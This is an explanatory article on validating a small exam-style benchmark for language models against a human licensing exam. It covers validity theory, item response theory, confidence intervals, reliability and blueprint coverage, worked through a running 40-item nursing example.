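# Validating a Small LLM Benchmark Against Human Exams

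## What it means for a model test to match an exam

Developers test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks imitate exams that people sit, such as medical licensing papers and university entrance tests. An exam-style benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions for models, based on a test written for people (the original exam). Validating such a benchmark means finding out whether its scores support the conclusions that developers and readers draw from them, particularly whether a model with a high score has the knowledge or skill that the original exam measures in people. That knowledge or skill is the competence, which psychometricians (specialists in measuring mental abilities) call the construct.

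Exams save developers work because a professional body has already decided what a nurse or a lawyer ought to know, experts have written the questions and agreed on the answers, and a computer can mark the paper in seconds. The results also need little explaining, since most readers have some idea what it takes to pass a bar exam. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on American admissions tests and school exams with the score distributions of human candidates, and the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 included similar tables. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) cite these tables in *Position*, which argues against giving human tests to AI at all.

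*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that 38.2% took material from human exams or other existing sources, and 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their tasks. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers said it measured.

### Four ways to borrow an exam

The simplest way to match a model test to an exam is to reuse the exam's questions unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists IgakuQA, a benchmark of 1,471 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2018 to 2022. Reuse keeps the exact wording that human candidates saw, so any data the exam body has on how people did on a question still applies. But it also raises the risk of contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers appear in a model's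 training data. Reuse also keeps design choices that made sense only for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles numbers that make it harder.

A developer can also translate the questions. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) reports model results on Spanish entrance exam questions in Spanish and English. Translation makes a word-for-word match with the training data less likely, but it can change how hard a question is. A question about Spanish grammar may no longer test what it was written to test once it is in English.

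When an exam body releases retired questions, a developer may draw a sample of them. How well the sample represents the exam depends on how it is drawn. Exams follow a plan, called a blueprint, that sets how many questions come from each topic, and models can perform very unevenly across topics. In the Spanish version of those entrance questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00 in biochemistry and 0.44 in advanced mathematics, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A sample with too many biochemistry questions would have inflated its overall score. Not all developers take this care. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of the benchmarks took their tasks exclusively from datasets that were readily available.

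The remaining option is to write new questions to the same plan. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language* (2024) describes TELEIA, a small Spanish test that includes 34 new questions modelled on the morphology and semantics items of a university's entrance exams. Its developers ran models on both the original exams and the new test, which few others do. Not all errors carried over. One model recognised English loanwords such as "email" and "bot" in the new test, though it had failed to do so in the original. New questions cannot have leaked word for word before they were written, but there is also no record of how people perform on them because no candidate has sat them.

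### The parts of a question

Test developers call a question and its answer options an item. The text that poses the problem is the stem, the right option is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. An invented item from a nursing exam has this stem: "A patient needs 250 mg of a drug. The solution contains 50 mg per millilitre. What volume should the nurse give?" The options are 0.2, 0.5, 5 and 12.5 mL.

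The correct answer is 5 mL, and each distractor is the result of a particular mistake. A candidate who divides the wrong way round gets 0.2, one who misplaces the decimal point gets 0.5, and one who multiplies the two numbers and then converts the units gets 12.5. Distractors written for people are thus based on the mistakes people tend to make. A model may make different mistakes, in which case it is less likely to choose these distractors and the item is easier for it than human results suggest.

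### A 40-question example

Suppose a developer writes 40 four-option items that follow the plan of a licensing exam. The exam has 200 questions and a pass mark of 65%, and the body that runs it publishes the candidates' results. The developer gives the items to 12 models, and one model gets 30 right, or 75%.

Some of those 30 may be luck, since a model that picked options at random would average 10 right out of 40. The guess-corrected score rescales accuracy so that random guessing comes out at 0 and a perfect paper at 1:

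guess-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For this model the score is (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.67. The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If the model knows k answers and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, then k + (40 − k)/4 = 30, so k is about 26.7, or 67% of the 40 questions. The pass mark needs the same correction before the two are compared. If the licensing exam also has four options per question, its 65% pass mark becomes 0.53.

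The assumption of blind guessing is crude. A test-taker who can rule out two wrong options of four has an even chance on the other two, and the correction leaves some of that luck in the score. Models can also favour a particular option letter. The correction is still worth making, especially when two tests differ in their number of options. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* uses Cohen's kappa, which has the same form. It subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement with the answer key, then divides the result by one minus chance agreement.

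### People and models, exam and benchmark

People and language models can each take both the human exam and the benchmark, which gives four sets of scores. Nearly all the evidence about an exam-style benchmark comes from comparing one of these sets with another.

| | Original exam | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Usually published, often only as pass rates or score distributions | Usually missing |
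| **Models** | Sometimes published | Published with the benchmark |

What a comparison shows depends on who takes which test. Giving the original exam to both models and people shows how their total scores compare. Giving models both tests shows whether the benchmark ranks them in the same order as the exam does. Giving people both tests shows whether the benchmark could replace the exam for the population the exam was made for. Giving the same benchmark items to people and models shows whether the same items are hard for both.

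Readers most often see models on the benchmark compared with people on the exam, as in "The model scored 75% and the pass mark is 65%." This comparison changes both the test-taker and the test, so if the benchmark's 40 new items are easier than the exam's 200 old ones, the model's ten-point margin may have nothing to do with its competence.

Each cell is a summary, such as an average or a pass rate, of a larger table that Stanford AIMS Lab calls the response matrix. The matrix has one row for each test-taker and one column for each item, and each entry records how that test-taker did on that item. The summary is enough for comparing totals, but any analysis of particular items needs the matrix. Developers can easily save it for models, but exam bodies often don't release it for people.

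The missing data are human scores on the benchmark, which are expensive to collect because someone has to recruit and test candidates. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 32.4% of benchmarks included a comparison to a human baseline, but that baseline did not necessarily come from people taking the benchmark itself. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) objects that a surprising number of tests claim to measure human-like performance without any human data.

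Human results borrowed from another test can be a misleading baseline for a model. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioural experiments from psychology, documents this problem unusually openly. One level of its scoring uses 31 human baselines. Twenty-four come from participant data released by earlier studies, three come from statistics in a published paper, and the developers set the other four themselves. None comes from people doing the benchmark's own version of a task. On a visual recognition task, the benchmark's pictures are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would probably score above the baseline, and the agents look better against it than they should. A test that imitates an exam can also turn out easier than the original.

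*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For a licensing exam, the right sample would be candidates for the licence, since most adults would fail.

### Three claims that one score may carry

A developer who reports a score of 75% on the 40 items could mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as proof of another.

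The good-score claim is that the model would do well on the original exam, for instance that it would pass. The claim concerns only the total score, so a model that had memorised the answers would satisfy it. The developer can check it directly by giving the model the 200 original questions. Otherwise, the developer needs evidence that the 40 new questions are about as hard as the original ones.

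The ranking claim is that the benchmark puts models in the same order as the exam would. This can be true even when the good-score claim is false. If the new items are ten points easier for every model, all 12 scores are too high but the order is still right. The right order may be enough for someone choosing one of the 12 models, but it would have to hold among the closely scored models at the top, where the choice usually lies.

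The same-competence claim is that the score reflects in a model what it reflects in a person. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the term construct equivalence for the underlying issue of whether a construct means the same thing for LLMs as for people. A headline that says a model has passed a medical exam usually suggests the same-competence claim, because readers assume the model has the other abilities of people who pass, such as explaining their answers or noticing when a case doesn't fit the textbook. The exam tests little of this directly. People who score well tend to have these abilities, but whether the same is true of models is an empirical question.

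Evidence for the ranking claim doesn't by itself show that the two tests measure the same competence. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, and statisticians call this common dimension a general factor. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. So if the 12 models rank in the same order on the nursing items and the nursing exam, they might have ranked in that order on a law exam too.

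### Validity as an argument

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test score. The 40 items can therefore be called valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation. They may support the ranking claim well and the same-competence claim hardly at all. Theorists have disagreed for decades about what such support must consist of, and the disagreement matters more for models than for people.

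Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, treated a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that tie it to other constructs and to observable things. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking whether the scores match them. Later writers separate two kinds of prediction, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to LLMs. Scores should correlate with other measures of the same capability (convergent validity), and those correlations should distinguish the capability from others (discriminant validity).

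Cronbach and Meehl also discussed using one test in place of another, a case very close to an exam-style benchmark. Their example is a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. They held that what is known about the old test applies to the new one only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a test's scores rather than to the test itself, and that this meaning depends on who is responding as well as on the items. There are two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct it is meant to measure, as 40 items may skip topics that 200 cover. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which can make a test too hard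 for some test-takers (heavy reading in a test of science knowledge) or too easy. Messick wrote that a test can be too easy because of stray clues in the format of an item or because some test-takers already know the material well, such as a familiar passage in a reading test. The latter closely resembles contamination in language model benchmarks.

Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in which researchers write out each inference that leads from the answers to the conclusion, then look for evidence for each one. In the example, the model got 30 of the 40 items right. From this, researchers might infer that it would do about as well on other items written to the same plan, then that it would do about as well on the licensing exam, and finally that it has the competence the exam measures in people. The first two inferences may hold even if the third fails.

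In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued for a simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations may be a sign of this causal relationship, but they do not make a test valid.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) considers what three accounts of construct validity imply for LLMs. The causal account is hard to satisfy because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in the ways we associate with reasoning. Research that looks inside models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a place name or addition. Messick's and Kane's approach avoids that difficulty, but Freiesleben thinks it does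 little to help define the construct. The remaining option is Cronbach and Meehl's network, which is more practical with models because researchers can give the same model hundreds of tests, far more than a human volunteer would accept. Researchers have to specify the network before the benchmark, so that they record the expected correlations before seeing the scores.

Freiesleben has large and contested capabilities in mind, such as reasoning and morality. A licensing exam is an easier case, because its plan already says in some detail what the competence covers. Kane's chain is therefore probably the handier tool here, with the network coming in at the last link, where the word "competence" starts to promise more than the exam contains. (The accounts are less opposed than they sound, and Freiesleben cites proposals to treat them as complementary.)

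Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation, so a new one can usually be checked only against older ones that may be invalid themselves. A developer who can use the original exam has an advantage, because a well-run licensing exam has evidence for its validity. But that evidence concerns people and does not automatically apply to models. Freiesleben notes that even established intelligence tests meet some of their validity conditions only relative to the test-taker. One such condition is that the items are independent of whoever takes the test, which may not hold for a model trained on much of the internet. If the models' scores on the benchmark and the exam disagree, either test may be at fault, or the two may not measure the same thing. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, which seems right for 40 items that no candidate has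 tried.

### Difficulty, discrimination and reliability

Testing any link of the chain takes a few standard measures. Item difficulty is how hard an item is for a given group, in the simplest case the share of the group that gets it wrong. If 30% of candidates miss the dosage question, its difficulty is 0.30. (Many exam reports print the share who got it right and call that the difficulty, so it pays to check which way the figures run.)

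Discrimination is how well an item separates strong from weak test-takers. A rough measure is the share of the strongest third who answer correctly minus the share of the weakest third who do. If those shares are 90% and 40%, the item's discrimination is 0.50. An item on which weak test-takers do better than strong ones has a negative value, and very often its answer key is wrong.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers rather than chance. If the variance of the candidates' scores is 100 and real differences account for 80 of it, the reliability is 0.80. The figure depends on the group, so the same 40 items could sort a mix of beginners and experts well but barely distinguish 12 models of nearly equal strength, because chance would account for most of the variation in the models' scores.

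Item response theory (IRT) brings difficulty and discrimination together in one model of how a test-taker meets an item. It is a family of formulas for the probability of a correct answer, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists three of them as standard for right-or-wrong data. In the two-parameter version the probability is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination. The probability of a correct answer is one half when ability equals difficulty, and a determines how quickly it changes as the two diverge. With a = 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and one a unit below has a 12% chance. With a = 0.5 the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling the two apart. The simpler Rasch model gives all items the same a.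 The three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing, which would be near 0.25 for a four-option item.

The values of a and b come from one group's answers and may differ for another group. Suppose that, with people and models on one common scale, the dosage item has a = 1 for both but b = 0.5 for people and b = −1.5 for models. A person with an ability of 0 would then get it right 38% of the time, and a model with the same ability would get it right 82% of the time. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that an item is easier for one group than for another among test-takers of equal overall ability. Total scores can hide DIF completely, since an item that favours models may be offset by one that favours people.

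## Statistical limits of a small question set

In the running example, one model answered 30 of the 40 items correctly, which put it ten points above the licensing exam's 65% pass mark. It would probably have scored differently on another 40 items written to the same plan, because any set of questions covers only some of what a model knows. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the observed score. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of samples. Here, the true value is the share of all items of this kind, written and unwritten, that the model would answer correctly.

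### What 30 out of 40 can show

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for small samples. For an observed accuracy p on n items it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 correct answers out of 40 it runs from 60% to 86%. The pass mark lies inside this range, so the score fits a model that would pass comfortably and also one that would fail. Correcting for guessing makes no difference, because it moves the pass mark by the same rule as the interval.

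A model that answers 300 of 400 items correctly scores 75%, with a confidence interval from 70.5% to 79.0%, well above the 65% pass mark. Ten times as many items make the interval only about three times as narrow, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items. With 88 items, the interval around a score of 75% would just exclude the pass mark.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which items were chosen for the test. If the new items are easier than the exam's, the interval surrounds the wrong value, and adding more easy items only narrows it around that value.

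### Why the usual formula fails

Developers who publish error bars mostly use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approaches a bell curve (the normal distribution) as their number grows. For 30 out of 40, the formula gives 62% to 88%, which is close to the Wilson interval. For 38 out of 40, it gives 88% to 102%. For a perfect score, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the model never makes a mistake. The formula fails here because it estimates the spread from the observed errors, and a strong model makes few or none on a short test. The Wilson intervals are 83% to 99% for 38 out of 40 and 91% to 100% for a perfect score.

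Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated benchmark results for models whose true accuracy they had set. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling a model's results thousands of times to see how much the average varies, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

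Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the results. For 30 correct answers out of 40, both methods give about 60% to 86%, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of preference.

Newer simulations cover the range where most small benchmarks fall. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods on sets of 15 to 100 items. For right-or-wrong scores, these shares of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy:

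| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Some simulated models got only 2% of items right and others got 98%, and the usual formula does worst at those extremes. The gap between the two methods was smaller when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results. With 30 items, coverage was 91% for the usual formula and 96% for the Wilson interval. Even so, there is no reason to use the usual formula on a 40-item set, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

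Both methods treat the 40 answers as independent, which they may not be. Licensing exams often ask several questions about one patient, and a model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups of related questions gave intervals with the right coverage. Suppose the 40 questions cover eight cases, with five questions each, and answers about the same case correlate at 0.2. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be for independent questions, so the 40 questions give about as much information as 22 independent ones.

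### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model answers 33 of the same 40 items correctly. Both models get the same 28 items right and the same five wrong. Of the remaining seven, the second model gets five right and the first model gets the other two.

Only those seven items bear on which model is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and seven tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, 58 times in 128. The exact McNemar test therefore gives a p-value of 0.45, so a three-item lead is quite ordinary between equally good models. No three-item lead could be significant at the usual 5% level, since even a 3–0 split has a p-value of 0.25. The smallest lead that could be significant is six items with no losses, or 15 percentage points on this benchmark.

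The exact test is somewhat strict with so few disagreements. Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.29 here. For the size of the difference, the same simulations support using Bonett and Price's interval, whose coverage was at least 90% in every scenario. This interval runs from the second model being 7 points behind the first to being 21 points ahead, so the data don't establish whether the second model is better or the two are equal.

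Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison considerably more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with an exam. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference in ability if both students took the same exam. In the example, the margin of error on the difference is about ±18 points when the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated, and about ±13 when they are paired item by item. Pairing requires each model's answers to the individual items, so others can't do it if a developer publishes only total scores.

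Comparing 12 models means testing 66 pairs. With a 5% false alarm rate, about three pairs would be flagged even if all the models were equally good. Corrections for multiple comparisons can keep the chance of any false alarm across all 66 pairs at 5%, but they make each comparison stricter. As a result, 40 items can usually separate the best from the worst among models of widely varying ability, but they provide little evidence about the order of models ranked next to each other.

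### More items or more runs

A language model picks each word at random from a weighted list of possibilities, so it can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Lowering a setting called temperature can reduce this randomness but doesn't always remove it. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) gave six models a set of 100 questions about compass directions and another of 5,760, repeating each up to 30 times. No combination of settings made every model's answers identical from run to run. The same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 83.3% on the small set through Microsoft's service and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a statistically significant difference over 90 runs.

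With the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, Blackwell and colleagues rarely needed more than three runs to predict the average score to within a range one percentage point wide. That range applies only to the same questions. A model that gets the same 84 out of 100 right on every run still has a Wilson interval from 76% to 90% for its score on other questions of that kind.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar items. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which items were chosen, so a difference between two models can be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Sometimes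 only the fixed set matters, as in Wang's example of driving tests whose questions are public, where the goal is to know those questions. A developer who writes 40 new items to draw conclusions about a 200-question exam, however, needs generalized accuracy.

A short formula shows what repeated runs can do for it. With N items and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/R) / N

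B is how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and W is the average variance between runs on a single item. Running each item more times reduces only the W term, while adding items reduces both terms.

How much that matters depends on the ratio of W to B. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. An unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that varied most.

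If the nursing items behaved as those programming problems did for the median model, one run of 40 items would have a margin of error of about ±13.4 points by the usual formula, which is good enough for a comparison. Unlimited runs of the same items would reduce the margin to 11.6 points. One run of 80 items would reduce it to 9.5 and take less computing than three runs of the original 40.

It is also a mistake to count repeated answers to the same question as if they were answers to different questions. Five runs of 40 items produce 200 answers, and if 150 are correct, the Wilson interval is 69% to 80%. The model now appears to clear the pass mark, although the repeated runs added no new questions. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals pooled in this way were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. With properly calculated intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs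 in their ranking were indistinguishable.

Their problems were unusually clear-cut and their temperature was fairly low, so repeated runs may matter more elsewhere. But multiple-choice data support the same conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the budget first on more questions and then on different wordings of the prompt. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) likewise finds that adding questions reduces variance most, and advises against repeating the same wording for that purpose.

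Extra runs are more useful for the ranking claim than for the good-score claim. Similar models tend to find the same items hard, so subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels much of the variation between items, and randomness in the answers makes up a larger share of what remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable with one run each, but by only 2 to 4 points after averaging over many runs. Randomness in the answers matters less at lower temperatures. On another programming test, variation between runs dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between items at 0.2. Even for the ranking claim, extra runs don't remove the uncertainty from having only 40 items. Two or three runs are still worth making for either claim, because W can't be estimated from a single run.

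### Reliability and the length of a test

Confidence intervals describe one score. Reliability describes how well a test separates a whole group of test-takers, and it too depends on the number of items. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test after someone makes it k times as long with items of the same kind:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the old reliability. If 40 items have a reliability of 0.70, then 80 items have 1.40 / 1.70 = 0.82. The reasoning behind the formula is simple. Doubling the test doubles each test-taker's real lead or deficit, counted in items, and so multiplies the variance from real differences by four. Lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out, and their variance only doubles. A variance made up of 70 parts real difference and 30 parts chance becomes 280 parts and 60 parts, and 280 out of 340 is 0.82.

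Further gains in reliability require many more items. Reaching 0.90 would take about 155, nearly four times the original number. The formula also applies to shortening a test, which is how most exam-style benchmarks are made. If the 200-question licensing exam has a reliability of 0.90, 40 questions of the same quality would have a reliability of about 0.64.

Developers can estimate r from a single sitting by splitting the 40 items into two halves and correlating the models' scores on them. That correlation is the reliability of a 20-item test, so they apply the formula with k = 2. Two halves that correlate at 0.54 imply a reliability of 0.70 for the full set.

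Narrowing the content makes high reliability easy to get. Forty dosage calculations would probably correlate with each other more strongly than 40 items spread over the whole exam plan, but would leave out most of what a nurse has to know.

A more common mistake is to reuse the exam body's reliability figure, even though reliability depends on the group being tested. Suppose chance adds a standard deviation of 5 points to benchmark scores. If the 12 models range from small and old to large and new, their real abilities might have a standard deviation of 10 points, for a reliability of 100 / 125 = 0.80. Among only the leading models, the standard deviation might be 3 points, and the reliability of the same 40 items drops to 9 / 34 = 0.26.

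*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports a similar drop in benchmarks where an LLM grades other models' open-ended answers. When the analysis included only ten leading models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four item sets. Multiple-choice exams don't need an LLM judge, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the cause of the drop is the same. A developer reporting reliability among models has to calculate it from models' scores and should say which models were used.

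### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Low reliability also hides relationships between tests. If the developer gives the 12 models both the 40 items and the full licensing exam, chance errors on each test blur the correlation between them. Psychometricians call this attenuation and correct for it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

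If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.70 for the benchmark and 0.90 for the exam, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.90) = 0.76. This estimates how strongly the two tests would correlate if neither contained chance errors.

The 0.79 in the denominator is the highest correlation one would expect to observe between these tests even if they measured exactly the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl required a very high correlation before one test replaces another, which here would mean a correlation close to 0.79. A developer who expected a correlation close to 1 would reject a good benchmark because it has few questions.

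The correction can also make a bad benchmark look good. If the exam's reliability of 0.90 comes from human candidates and its true reliability among these models is 0.60, the corrected correlation rises from 0.76 to 0.93 without any new evidence. With only 12 models, the observed correlation of 0.60 is already very uncertain, and dividing by 0.79 increases both the estimate and its uncertainty. The formula also assumes that chance errors on the two tests are unrelated. If the tests share leaked questions, a model that has memorised them scores higher on both, which makes the correlation too high even before correction.

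### When strong models answer nearly everything

An item helps rank test-takers only if some of them get it wrong. Suppose a newer set of 12 models shows a ceiling effect, with all of them scoring between 37 and 40 on the benchmark. An item that every model answers correctly adds one point to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking. If 34 of the items are like this, the ranking depends only on the other six.

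Testing models with similar scores also lowers the correlation between benchmark and exam, an effect called restriction of range. Suppose the two correlate at 0.80 across a wide mix of models, and a developer repeats the study with models whose benchmark scores vary only 30% as much. Even if the relationship between the tests hasn't changed, the correlation falls to about 0.37. A low correlation among leading models is therefore weak evidence against a benchmark. For the same reason, a high correlation across a very mixed group does little to show that the benchmark can rank the leaders.

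Differences between scores near the ceiling may have little to do with competence. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks on which strong models appeared to make many mistakes. Benchmark errors, such as faulty reference solutions, accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts examined. Similar errors would distort scores more in a set of only 40 questions. If two answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 38. A model that scores 40 has given two wrong answers that match the key, which is a reason to suspect contamination.

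The original exam may not help much at this level either. A licensing exam is meant to separate candidates who are fit to practise from those who are not, so its writers need questions that discriminate near the pass mark. They have little reason to distinguish very good candidates from excellent ones, and strong models may all perform at those levels.

One remedy is to use harder items, or items on which models are known to differ. Anand tried the latter, scoring candidate items in advance and keeping those that separated models best. Differences between models made up about 17% of the variance in the resulting set, compared with 4% to 5% on two popular benchmarks, though an unscreened third set reached 19%. In an exam-style benchmark, however, the items that best separate today's models may be concentrated in a few difficult topics, and a set made of them would then no longer follow the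 exam's plan. Difficulty also does not make a small sample safe. Wang accepts a single success as convincing when a model solves an important open problem, because nobody solves one by luck, but a model can guess the right answer to a four-option item however hard it is.

### Short versions of long benchmarks

Some researchers have nevertheless reported very good results with small sets. In the best-known example, *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber et al., 2024) estimated models' scores on all of MMLU from only 100 of its questions, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. For a model with a true accuracy of 65%, a random sample of 100 questions would miss by nearly 4 points on average, so the estimates were apparently more accurate than random sampling allows with that many questions.

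They could do so because they already had the full MMLU results of many earlier models. They used these results to fit an item response model, which described each question by its difficulty and the abilities it seemed to require. They grouped questions with similar descriptions, picked the one nearest the centre of each group, and weighted it by the size of the group. A new model answered only the selected questions. They used its answers to estimate its abilities and then predict its results on the thousands of questions it had not answered. Most of the information that a random sample would have lacked came from the answers of earlier models.

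Polo and colleagues wanted to save computing, and accurately predicting the long score is enough for that, but it doesn't make the short test valid. If MMLU contains wrong answer keys or leaked questions, a good short version reproduces their effect on the score. If the full benchmark measures something other than knowledge of the subjects it lists, the short version does too. The method also needs a long benchmark that many models have already completed, so it can't help a developer who has just written 40 new items. It might help one who wants to shorten the 200-question exam, but only after many models have answered all 200 questions.

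Later work found that benchmarks could be shortened less than earlier results suggested. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested several selection methods, including the one from *tinyBenchmarks*, by checking whether the short set ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They counted a method as consistent if it agreed with the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, no method could consistently rank two models 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, 51% of the comparisons among models of one common size were unlikely to match the full benchmark. Ranking similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as the selected sets.

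The selection also depends on new models behaving like old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers chose questions using only weaker models and then tested the strongest 30%. Most of the selection methods did worse than averaging scores on a random sample of questions. Any benchmark that developers keep using faces the same problem, since the next model they test will probably be stronger than those used to choose the questions. Someone cutting a 200-question exam down to 40 can avoid relying on earlier models' answers by drawing questions at random within each topic of the exam plan.

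## Checking the questions with experts, human candidates and unseen items

A developer needs subject experts and candidates like those who sit the licensing exam to check whether the 40 items are of the same kind as the exam's questions. Confidence intervals don't show this.

### Matching items to the exam plan

An exam's plan sets each topic's share of the questions and often the skill a question should require, such as recalling a fact or applying it to a patient. A developer can turn the plan into a grid, with topics as rows and skills as columns, and ask experts to put every benchmark item in a cell. The people who wrote the items are unsuitable for this because they know what they intended each item to test.

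A blind rating avoids the problem. Two or more nurse educators receive the 40 new items and 40 retired exam questions, unlabelled and in random order. They answer each question before seeing the key, choose its cell in the grid, and rate how relevant it is to a new nurse's work. The retired questions provide a baseline. If the raters put only 75% of them in the cell that the exam body chose, 75% is a good result for the new items. If two raters independently reject the answer in the key, the key is probably wrong.

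Suppose the raters sort the 40 nursing items like this, and the model with 30 correct answers earns them as the last column shows:

| Topic | Questions in the exam | Expected among 40 | Found among the 40 | Model's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and dosage | 30 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Acute and surgical care | 60 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Long-term and community care | 50 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Mental health | 30 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
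| Law, ethics and communication | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The benchmark has too many dosage questions, which are easy to write, and the model is good at them. Weighting the model's accuracy in each topic by that topic's share of the exam lowers its score from 75% to 70%. This correction is rough because the figure for law and ethics comes from only three items. Replacing some dosage questions with new ones on law would be better.

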